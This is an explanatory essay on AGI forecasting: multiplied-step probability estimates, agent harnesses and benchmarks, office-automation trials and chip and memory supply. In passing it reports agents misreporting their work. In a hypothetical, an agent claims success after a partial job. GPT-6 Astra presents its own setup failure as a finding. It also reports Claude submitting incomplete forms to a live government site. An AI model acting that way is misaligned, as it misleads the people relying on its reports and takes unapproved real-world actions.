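The learning step depends on the difference between games and the physical world. DeepMind's AlphaZero could teach itself the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. A self-driving car has neither advantage. Simulated roads are imperfect, so companies send out fleets to drive millions of miles and pay people to supervise and label the results. Running 10,000 copies of an AI in parallel doesn't help much if each has to wait for results from the real world.

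Running costs lower the probability estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* more than any other step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that for AGI to be cheap enough, better software and hardware together would have to beat the cost efficiency of the time, or the efficiency of the human brain, by a factor of at least 100,000. They were also unimpressed by existing robots. In the online discussion of the paper, one of them pointed out that plenty of people around the world would happily operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any employers have hired them to do it. If robots under human control can't do most physical jobs, a human-level AI couldn't do those jobs with the same robots either.

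The two forecasters who gave the 0.4% estimate still expected AI to become "wildly more powerful" over the coming decades, and they gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. Under the contest's definition, even a plainly superhuman AI wouldn't count if it was expensive.

The figure is low largely because the definition requires wide use. Without the steps for running costs, robots, and mass production of chips and power, the probabilities of the remaining seven steps multiply to about 9%, more than 20 times the full estimate. The 9% is a rough guide to when such a system could exist at any price, and it is slightly high because training also needs chips.

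Another entry in the same contest arrived at about 14%, or 35 times as much. It accepted several kinds of evidence that AGI had arrived, including lasting growth of 6% a year in the world economy, so AI had more than one way to qualify. The method was also more forgiving. It took a weighted average of four earlier forecasts, which gave 24.8%, and then listed 28 developments that could help or hinder AGI, each with its own odds and a weight for its importance. Robots that cut hair got odds of only 10%, but they also got a low weight, so their absence hardly mattered. The heaviest drag was that companies would keep moving work to countries with cheap labour instead of automating it. The list gave a median of 10.2%, which counted for three-quarters of the final answer:

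0.25 × 24.8% + 0.75 × 10.2% ≈ 13.9%

These weights are hard to defend, because nobody could check whether cheap labour abroad deserves 0.7 or 0.3. But the comparison shows that the form of the calculation matters, since a single impossible step reduces the estimate to zero when the probabilities are multiplied, but lowers it only somewhat in a weighted average.

### When multiplying is valid

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. Forecasters who leave out that condition can make large errors.

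Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes cheap to run. If it does, demand soars and investors pay for new chip factories, so the chance of mass chip production is 80%. If AI stays expensive, that chance is only 20%. The overall chance of mass chip production is then also 50%:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A forecaster who treats the two steps as independent multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%. The right answer is 50% × 80%, or 40%. The relative error grows with every step. If ten steps each have a 50% chance overall but an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is 6.7%, but treating them as independent gives 0.1%.

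Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss an example of this. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump even odds at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Surviving the early stages showed that Trump was stronger than Silver had assumed, so his odds in the later stages should have been well above even.

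Their own calculation is formally valid because they used conditional probabilities. In the discussion, one of them explained that some of their unconditional estimates were far lower, since progress towards AGI would speed up the other steps. It is unclear whether they raised the later numbers enough. It is hard to imagine a world with AGI algorithms that learn faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour to run, and then estimate how many power stations people would build there. A forecaster who doesn't fully imagine that world will give an estimate based on present conditions.

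A defence of the estimate in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* points out that if training an early AGI takes a vast amount of computation, that AGI can't help build the factories that supply that computation. Only predecessors such as better narrow AI or an expensive human-level system can help. This is correct, but it makes the forecast depend on how useful those predecessors are, and in 2023 the best available example was GPT-4.

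### Obstacles that only cause delay

The most detailed critic in the discussion, a commenter called Paul, objected to multiplying probabilities at all. He argued that a war or a chip shortage makes AGI harder but not impossible, so forecasters should add up the delays and see whether the total runs past 2043. He compared multiplying to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average. For symmetrical quantities, this gives 1 in 32, but the true chance is 1 in 2 because high values can offset low ones.

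If the cost of running an AI has to fall 1,000-fold, better software could contribute a factor of 200 and better chips a factor of 5. A forecaster who required at least a 30-fold improvement from each would wrongly count this as a failure. Paul later conceded that part of his criticism was unfair, because the estimate of running costs already combined software and hardware. But the criticism still applies to other steps, where progress on one can reduce what another requires. A very capable AI could do useful physical work with clumsy robots, and efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips the world has to produce.

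The reply was that the figures for wars, pandemics and depressions already allowed for this. They give the chance that such an event doesn't delay AGI beyond 2043, and most wars wouldn't. The figures are low because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI, if it came by then, to come near the end of the period, when even a short delay could push it past 2043. If everything else were ready by 2032, a three-year war would still leave eight years before 2043. Early success on the technical steps should therefore raise these figures too.

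If companies work on several hurdles at once, the slowest one determines when AGI arrives. Suppose that, starting in 2026, building agent platforms takes three years, lowering running costs takes four and developing the hardware takes six. If each project had to wait for the previous one, AGI would arrive in 2039. If all three ran at the same time, it would arrive in 2032, when the hardware was ready, and finishing the agent platforms two years early or late would not change that date.

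Even if work on agent platforms, hardware and lower costs happens in parallel, AGI would still have to wait for the slowest of the three, and nobody knows in advance which that will be. If each had a 50% chance of being achieved by 2032, for example, the chance of achieving all three by then would be only 12.5% if they were independent, but 50% if they succeeded or failed together.

Revenue is one link between agents, hardware and lower costs. An agent that can do only part of a job still earns money, which pays for chips, and more chips allow the experiments that make the next agent cheaper and more reliable. AI companies' revenue has already beaten forecasts, although nobody has overcome all the obstacles. AI-assisted engineering is another link, because the same coding models can improve the harness, the training methods and the inference software. It helps much less with physical work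 such as building power stations.

Paul thought automated research was among the most important considerations in forecasting AGI, because it would affect nearly every step at once. His opponent suggested that their main disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself, and Paul agreed.

### The steps that forecasters forget

Defenders of long lists can reasonably reply that people who estimate a date by intuition tend to picture the main invention and overlook everything else that has to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that intuition underrates how hard it is to meet many requirements together. For ten necessary steps to have even odds of all happening, each needs a probability of about 93% on average, given the steps before it. Few people would be that confident about cheap robots or the absence of a major war. On this view, a 50% forecast is the bolder claim, and modest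 uncertainty about each step can produce a very low total.

Their main cautionary example is self-driving cars. By 2023, companies had spent heavily for years on automating driving, which most teenagers learn in months, but self-driving cars still weren't widely available.

Critics who reject a list should therefore be able to say which steps are unnecessary or too pessimistic. When Paul's opponent asked him for his own numbers, Paul declined because he couldn't tell what the events were. How many chips count as "massive" production depends on how efficient the algorithms are, and how good the robots must be depends on the AI that controls them. This is a serious defect, since nobody can give a sensible probability for a vaguely defined event, and it makes the ten steps more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Paul also noted that a list of things that could lengthen timelines should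 have a matching list of things that could shorten them.

### What has changed since 2023

The algorithm step looks much more likely now. One of the two forecasters wrote in 2023 that the field clearly lacked the algorithms and data for AGI, though he called estimates above 60% completely reasonable. AI has since learned to finish software tasks that take people about a week and has solved famous problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues name two developments that should make planners rethink long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's latest time horizon falls short of the first, and Anthropic's own figure of 26% for AI-led research falls short of the second, but neither gap is large at recent rates of growth.

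Evidence on learning speed is mixed. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in Go, and this pattern fits the original reasoning. Reinforcement learning has progressed much further than a sceptic might have expected in 2023, but the expensive feedback that held back self-driving cars is still a problem elsewhere.

The estimate of running costs has held up less well. Paul understood it to assume that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip of the time performed roughly 10¹⁵, so one human-equivalent worker would have needed at least 100,000 chips. He objected that AI already matched people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation this implied. Today's coding agents, which run on chips shared among many users, also support his objection, at least for software, though doing *nearly all* tasks for $25 an hour is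 a harder test.

Better language models are little evidence of better robots, but the robotics step has become less relevant because TED-AI and LEAP's AGI cover only non-physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed a 30% chance that regulation would delay AGI past 2043, while the Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance of a regulatory delay of a year or more. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a stricter definition and expected less time to spare before 2043.

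Even if the first three steps were now certain, the other seven would limit the total probability to about 10%. Removing the robots step raises it to 17%. If AGI also came early enough for wars and regulation not to matter, only the 46% for chips and power would remain, and that should rise if AI companies can pay for what they need. The ten steps don't include a dependable agent platform, which suggests that even people who try to list every prerequisite can miss one.

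## Are agent platforms still holding AI back?

Ted Sanders, one of the two forecasters who left agent platforms off their list of ten steps, later helped measure how much a poor platform can lower a model's performance. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), he and Ilan Bigio tripled a model's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings in the software around it. Companies can fix such problems in weeks. Agents' poor judgement on open-ended work and their inability to learn a job by doing it have been much harder to fix, and better software around the model helps less with these.

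### One office task, from start to finish

Suppose a manager at a wholesale firm asks an agent to email every customer whose invoice is more than 60 days overdue and state the amount owed. A good clerk could do this in an afternoon.

The harness sends the model the request and a description of the tools it can use, and the model starts by searching the accounts for unpaid invoices. The loop runs until the model reports that the job is done, which it may do too early. If the search returns only the first 50 of 140 customers, the agent may email those 50 and report success.

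If the agent's tools connect directly to the accounting software, it gets clean records. Otherwise, it has to read images of the screen and click as a person would, and it may pick the wrong column. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, argued that missing context and fiddly details of computer use were holding back agents outside programming more than a lack of intelligence was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model set new records on tasks including computer use.

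Memory is a problem because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Search results and drafts soon fill it, and the platform then has to delete, summarise or store some of the text elsewhere. Suppose the agent read early on that a customer called Harlow disputes its invoice and should not get a reminder. If the platform has deleted that note by the time the agent reaches Harlow, the model will write the reminder anyway.

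Permissions determine which steps need a person's approval. The firm could let the agent draft emails but not send them, though the manager would then have to read 140 drafts. If the agent can send them itself, its mistakes reach customers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a news report of a similar mistake, in which Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa forms through a US State Department website during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use of the model. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

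A check tests the work against a condition it should meet, for example that the amounts in the emails add up to the overdue total in the accounts. When a check fails, the agent has to recover, and a careless recovery can do more damage than the original error. If the mail server sends a message but then times out, an agent that tries again will send the customer two reminders. The platform therefore must record every finished step, and it must check each email before sending it because nobody can take it back.

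It isn't clear what went wrong with the Harlow email. The harness may have deleted the note, the model may have failed to use it, or the firm may have agreed the matter by phone and never written it down.

### Why long tasks are hard

Small error rates add up over many steps. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the job, then:

chance of finishing n steps = pⁿ

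An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If checks catch nine in ten errors and the agent fixes those, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of finishing rises to 90%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
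| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine lets the agent do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents handle some tasks better than others, so their mistakes cluster instead of occurring independently. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it finishes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% predicted by the simple formula, which assumes independent errors. At 300 steps, it still finishes half of them, while the formula predicts 5%.

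METR's measurements show clustering of this kind. If errors were independent and equally likely at every moment, the tasks an agent completes half the time would be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were about 12 times as long. The model failed some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones.

Errors also cluster within a task. An agent that misreads "60 days overdue" as "60 days since the invoice date" sends dozens of wrong emails because of one mistake. Having the same model check the emails may not help, because it can misread the instruction the same way twice. To catch nine errors in ten, a check usually needs a source outside the model, such as the accounts or a person.

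Agents can recover from some mistakes, however. A coding agent can run the tests, see that its change broke something, undo the change and try again. Few office tasks have tests that good, which is probably one reason agents became useful for programming first.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest evidence that the platform matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games. An agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

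OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on this benchmark. Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

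They preserved the model's reasoning between moves and, when the history grew too long, summarised it (compaction) instead of deleting its beginning. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The organisation behind the benchmark then tested the newer GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that it keeps partly private:

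| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is at least 36 points, and at low effort it is 80. Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned when its reasoning was preserved, but with the standard harness it did worse at low effort than with no private reasoning at all. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

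The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. But the better harness gave the model no help with the games. It only stopped deleting the model's reasoning, so the skill was already in the model. A person whose memory disappeared after every move would also score badly. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

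Improvement in the model mattered at least as much as the harness. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. Preserving the reasoning then added another 37 points. Astra did better partly because it took much better notes, using a compact shorthand that it invented for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves. A strong enough model can therefore make up for some of a platform's faults.

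ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. It keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's models in the same way, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The standard score is a reasonable measure of how well a model performs on a bad platform, but a poor measure of what customers get, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. The result shows that a bad platform can hide most of a model's ability, but it doesn't show that today's commercial platforms do.

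These games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize points out that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world.

### Epoch AI tries to hand over its own work

Office work is a harder test. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own work to AI agents, and they failed every task (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI). Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular trial. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

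Each task in the trial has a list of requirements that an Epoch AI employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the share it meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could give the task to the model. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch AI published another round on November 17. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, with the work graded by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score roughly the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index did not predict their 17-point difference on this work.

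A model that scores 82% may have done less than 82% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and somebody still has to find and repair the rest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program ran and produced numbers, so no simple check would have caught the mistake, and someone had to ask whether the numbers made sense.

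Other failures also came from poor judgement. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer given the same task made a clean one. In November the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias checks its own work poorly, so more rounds of self-checking will catch fewer errors than the simple formula assumes.

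The trial makes AI look slightly worse than it is, because Epoch AI removed a task once AI could do it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks, "no model met the standard on any task" could remain true for years while AI takes over more and more of the work. The trial also covers only one small research organisation, whose staff care a lot about judgement and style.

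Tests elsewhere give very different numbers, depending on the work and on who judges it:

- The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts a success only if human judges think the work at least matches a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out, but the newer agents also had stronger software around them, so the model doesn't deserve all of the credit.
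- In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scores 75.5% on tasks in banking, law and consulting that take people several hours and use ordinary office software.
- Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on companies' private code. The best one, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. There are only ten tasks, but they include work such as billing and tax calculations, where each company has its own rules.

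### An agent in charge of a shop

Running a business is harder still, because mistakes cost money and the work never ends. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and published its own account, *Project Vend*. The agent could search the web, email suppliers, take notes, chat with customers and set prices. People from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, stocked the shelves.

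The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told some customers to send payment to an account that didn't exist. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

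Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent, but blamed many of its mistakes on a lack of support, such as clearer instructions and better business tools. It tried again later that year with newer models, better records of costs and customers, and a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the procedures, but it had also changed the models, so the effect of each is unclear. The shop was also tiny, and its customers enjoyed testing it.

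### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's self-driving work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would take about ten years to build useful agents, meaning ones that could work something like an employee or intern (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He thought the agents of the time lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly and couldn't remember what someone had told them. He considered these problems solvable but hard. He admitted that the ten-year figure was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

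Much of that intuition came from self-driving cars. Around 2014 Karpathy took a ride in a Waymo, and it drove perfectly. He thought a product was close, but more than a decade later he still considered self-driving unfinished. He describes the work as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

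Patel objected that much of that decade went into teaching cars to perceive the world and to have some common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Software is also much cheaper to copy than a car. Karpathy agreed that software is far easier than anything physical, but doubted that models generalise as well as Patel's argument implies. He added that software errors can do great harm, since one bad line of code can leak the private data of millions of people.

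Coding agents improved much sooner than Karpathy had expected. Willison (2026) quotes him in February 2026 saying that they "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he also thought that the models' intelligence had suddenly got well ahead of the tools, integrations and working practices around it. Four months earlier, he had listed intelligence among the abilities that agents lacked.

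He had greatly changed his mind about coding agents, but that didn't settle his original claim, which was about agents that work like an employee. When the interview came out, Willison (2025) already thought that agents able to replace a person and keep learning were clearly not coming in 2025, but that coding agents that were good at using tools had arrived.

The march of nines doesn't have to be slow. If each extra nine of reliability lets agents complete tasks ten times as long, adding nines at a steady rate makes task length grow exponentially, which is what METR finds. Task length now grows tenfold a year, so agents gain about one nine a year, roughly twice the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

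The same trend gives a rough estimate of when agents might become dependable. To go from completing about half of week-long software tasks to 99%, an agent would need a 50% horizon about 69 times as long if errors were independent, which would take 22 months at the present rate. If success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, as METR measured for Opus 4.6, the horizon would have to be nearly 4,000 times as long, which would take about three and a half years. These estimates put dependable agents between late 2028 and mid-2030, well before Karpathy's 2035. But they extend METR's curve far beyond what METR has measured, and they cover only software tasks with clear instructions.

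### Learning on the job

An employee who is of little use in the first week may be indispensable by the second year. An agent improves with experience only if its platform keeps notes or its developers retrain the model. Some people think this limitation alone will keep AI from replacing many workers, however capable it is at the start.

Patel compared how much a model retains from training with how much it holds in memory about the text it reads during a job. In the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, training stored about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model read. While the model is running, each token it reads takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text the model is currently reading to what a person is holding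 in mind. To learn on the job, a model would have to store the useful parts of that text permanently.

Notes are the simplest substitute. They work well for facts such as Harlow's dispute, but less well for skills that people can't put into words, like knowing which customers need a gentle email. Notes also help only if they change what the agent does. The shopkeeping agent had a note-taking tool but still went back to offering discounts.

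Developers can also retrain the model on records of its work. In *Continual Learning*, a talk at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Karanam argues that companies throw away trillions of tokens of agents' experience. He wants them to keep full records of what their agents do, test the agents on real work, and decide which lessons to train into the model and which to leave to the harness. Privacy makes this harder, because a lesson from one customer's files could end up in a model that serves that customer's competitors.

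On ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out unfamiliar rules with fewer actions than most people needed, which is evidence that models can already learn quickly within a single job. It is still uncertain whether an agent can build up that kind of knowledge over months at a particular company. The low scores on private code suggest that unwritten company rules are still a serious obstacle, though a newly hired engineer would struggle with them too.

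The lack of this ability matters less for the earliest AGI dates than for the later ones. A company that uses AI to do AI research can train its next model on its own code and experiments, and it releases new models every few months anyway. It doesn't have to wait for an agent that can learn the habits of a wholesale firm. But LEAP's AGI also has to master occupations that depend on years of knowing the same clients. Nobody has a good way to estimate when researchers will solve the problem. Patel said he couldn't tell whether it would take five years, ten or fifty.

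### Model, platform or organisation?

Changing one part at a time can show what is holding an agent back. If the same model succeeds with better software around it, the platform was the problem. If a capable person new to the job also fails with the same tools and documents, the organisation probably hasn't supplied what the job needs. If that person succeeds and better software doesn't help the agent, the problem is in the model.

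By this test, ARC-AGI-3 was mostly a platform problem that two settings fixed. In Epoch AI's trial, the problem seems to have been the model. The trial's designer worked from the same task as Fable 5.1, and a missing tool doesn't explain why Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery. A better platform might have flagged that 22% of the runs had returned nothing, but the model would still have had to work out why. The private-code results could be due to any of the three, since nobody has published scores for outside engineers on the same tasks.

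Platforms are therefore unlikely to delay the building of AGI by many years. The leading AI companies write their own harnesses, now with help from their models. Wide use will take more work, because each employer has to decide what an agent may do without asking.

Organisations are slower to change. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself. Even in programming, where agents are strongest, a study found that they produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it all (reported in October 2026 and linked by AI Forecast Ledger). Companies could remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code, but a model that prefers its own output to better human work isn't ready to do so alone.

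## Could a shortage of computing hardware delay AGI?

A chip factory takes years to build, whereas AI companies can rewrite a harness in weeks. Chips are already scarce, and their supply will probably grow more slowly later in the decade. This could push the later AGI dates back by years. It is less likely to stop a leading company from building a first AGI in the next year or two, because that company needs only a small share of the world's chips and is among the first to get them.

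### From silicon wafer to data centre

An AI chip is a package of several chips. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data. A thin layer of silicon carries the wiring between the two, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections in such a small space. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and also does this packaging, using a process called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

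Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. A company that wants more chips therefore waits about four months if the factories have room, and otherwise has to wait for a new factory.

The shortage has moved along this chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025, after which TSMC expanded and memory became the limit. One Epoch AI estimate is that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging over 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but there were hardly any other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging.

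Logic chips have since become harder to buy too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports shortages of TSMC's two most advanced processes in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects 2027 to be tighter still (Park, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). The company plans to double its output of 2-nanometre chips, the newest kind, in 2027. But its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but the extra 3-nanometre plant it announced in October won't start volume production until the first half of 2028 (Zhang, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

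TSMC's packaging capacity has grown about ninefold in three years. The figures below up to 2025 are those Epoch AI uses. The 2026 estimate and the 2028 plan come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), and the 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth from the year before |
|---|---|---|
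| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| End of 2026 | About 130,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (expected) | At least 200,000 | 1.5 times |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.3 times |

If these plans hold, growth will slow from nearly 100% a year to about 33%. TSMC could add more capacity than planned, but not quickly. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that a new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output and that its machines take six to eight months to arrive. Wafer counts are only a rough measure of computing power, since newer chips do more arithmetic per wafer.

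### Why memory is the tightest link

In late 2026 the worst shortage is in memory. SK Hynix told investors on October 28 that its customers want more than twice as much as it can supply, and that it has effectively sold all the HBM and ordinary memory it will make through 2029. Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, explains that those sales include orders still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. The contracts alone cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Packaging looks less tight. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a projection that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

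SK Hynix has an interest in telling investors that its products are scarce. But its operating profit that quarter was 80% of its revenue, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, and buyers don't usually pay such high prices if they can go elsewhere. Some customers are asking for stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve, so they can build more AI chips from the memory they get.

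Supply can keep growing even when it is "sold out through 2029", because a factory can sell its whole output every year and still produce more each year. SK Hynix expects its newest plant, M15X, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and it plans to open the first factory at a new site in Yongin in 2027. It still expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

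Part of the reason is that SK Hynix doesn't want to be left with a glut. Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, report that the company will put up new factory buildings early but open the clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand develops. That is sensible for the company, but it means that memory supply will follow demand for AI.

Electricity seems less of a constraint for now, though the evidence is indirect. SK Hynix expects cloud companies' secured power capacity to more than double in 2027, while their investment grows by over 60%. TSMC checks its customers' power supply, data-centre construction and finances before deciding how much to build, and it sent a team to the United States to do so. It still found more demand than it could meet. Chipmakers benefit from sounding confident, but TSMC would also be left with idle factories if its customers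 lacked the electricity to run their chips.

However, securing power is easier than generating it, and new power stations take years to build. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines Sam Altman's ambition to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and whether suppliers, including gas-turbine factories, could keep up. A gigawatt a week would be 52 a year, when each leading AI company had only one or two in total at the end of 2025. Near that pace, power could easily replace memory as the main constraint.

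The industry could afford to build many more chip factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could have paid for everything TSMC invested over the previous three years. But someone has to commit to new factories years before knowing whether the demand will last.

### One stock of chips, three uses

An AI company must divide its chips among training, experiments and serving customers. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that training Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, which 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about three months. Those chips would draw about 300 megawatts, or 15–30% of the power a leading company had in late 2025.

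AI companies use far more compute for experiments than for training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute, based on an analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Most of the rest goes on trying out ideas, many of which fail.

A company that runs short of chips therefore has to either limit how much customers use its models, and lose revenue that would have paid for more chips, or cut experiments, which will make its next model later or worse. Training is harder to cut once it has begun, because half a training run produces a much weaker model.

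Larger models make this choice harder. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov points out that a company can release a model too big for its hardware to serve efficiently, but only at a high price or with strict limits on use. He thought xAI might find this easier than its rivals because it had fewer users. A company could therefore have its best model working in its own laboratory well before it has enough suitable chips to offer the model to everyone.

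### Have chips nearly stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on cheaper hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that the problem is much deeper than a shortage, because physical limits on computing rule AGI out.

He first argues that the distance between a processor and its memory limits performance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel between the two, and a larger memory is slower because parts of it are further away. A manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but they would be idle while data arrived.

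Dettmers then argues that GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as moving from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and now 4-bit ones. Each halving lets a chip handle roughly twice as many numbers at a time, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so the numbers can't get much shorter. He expects gains from connecting chips better within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

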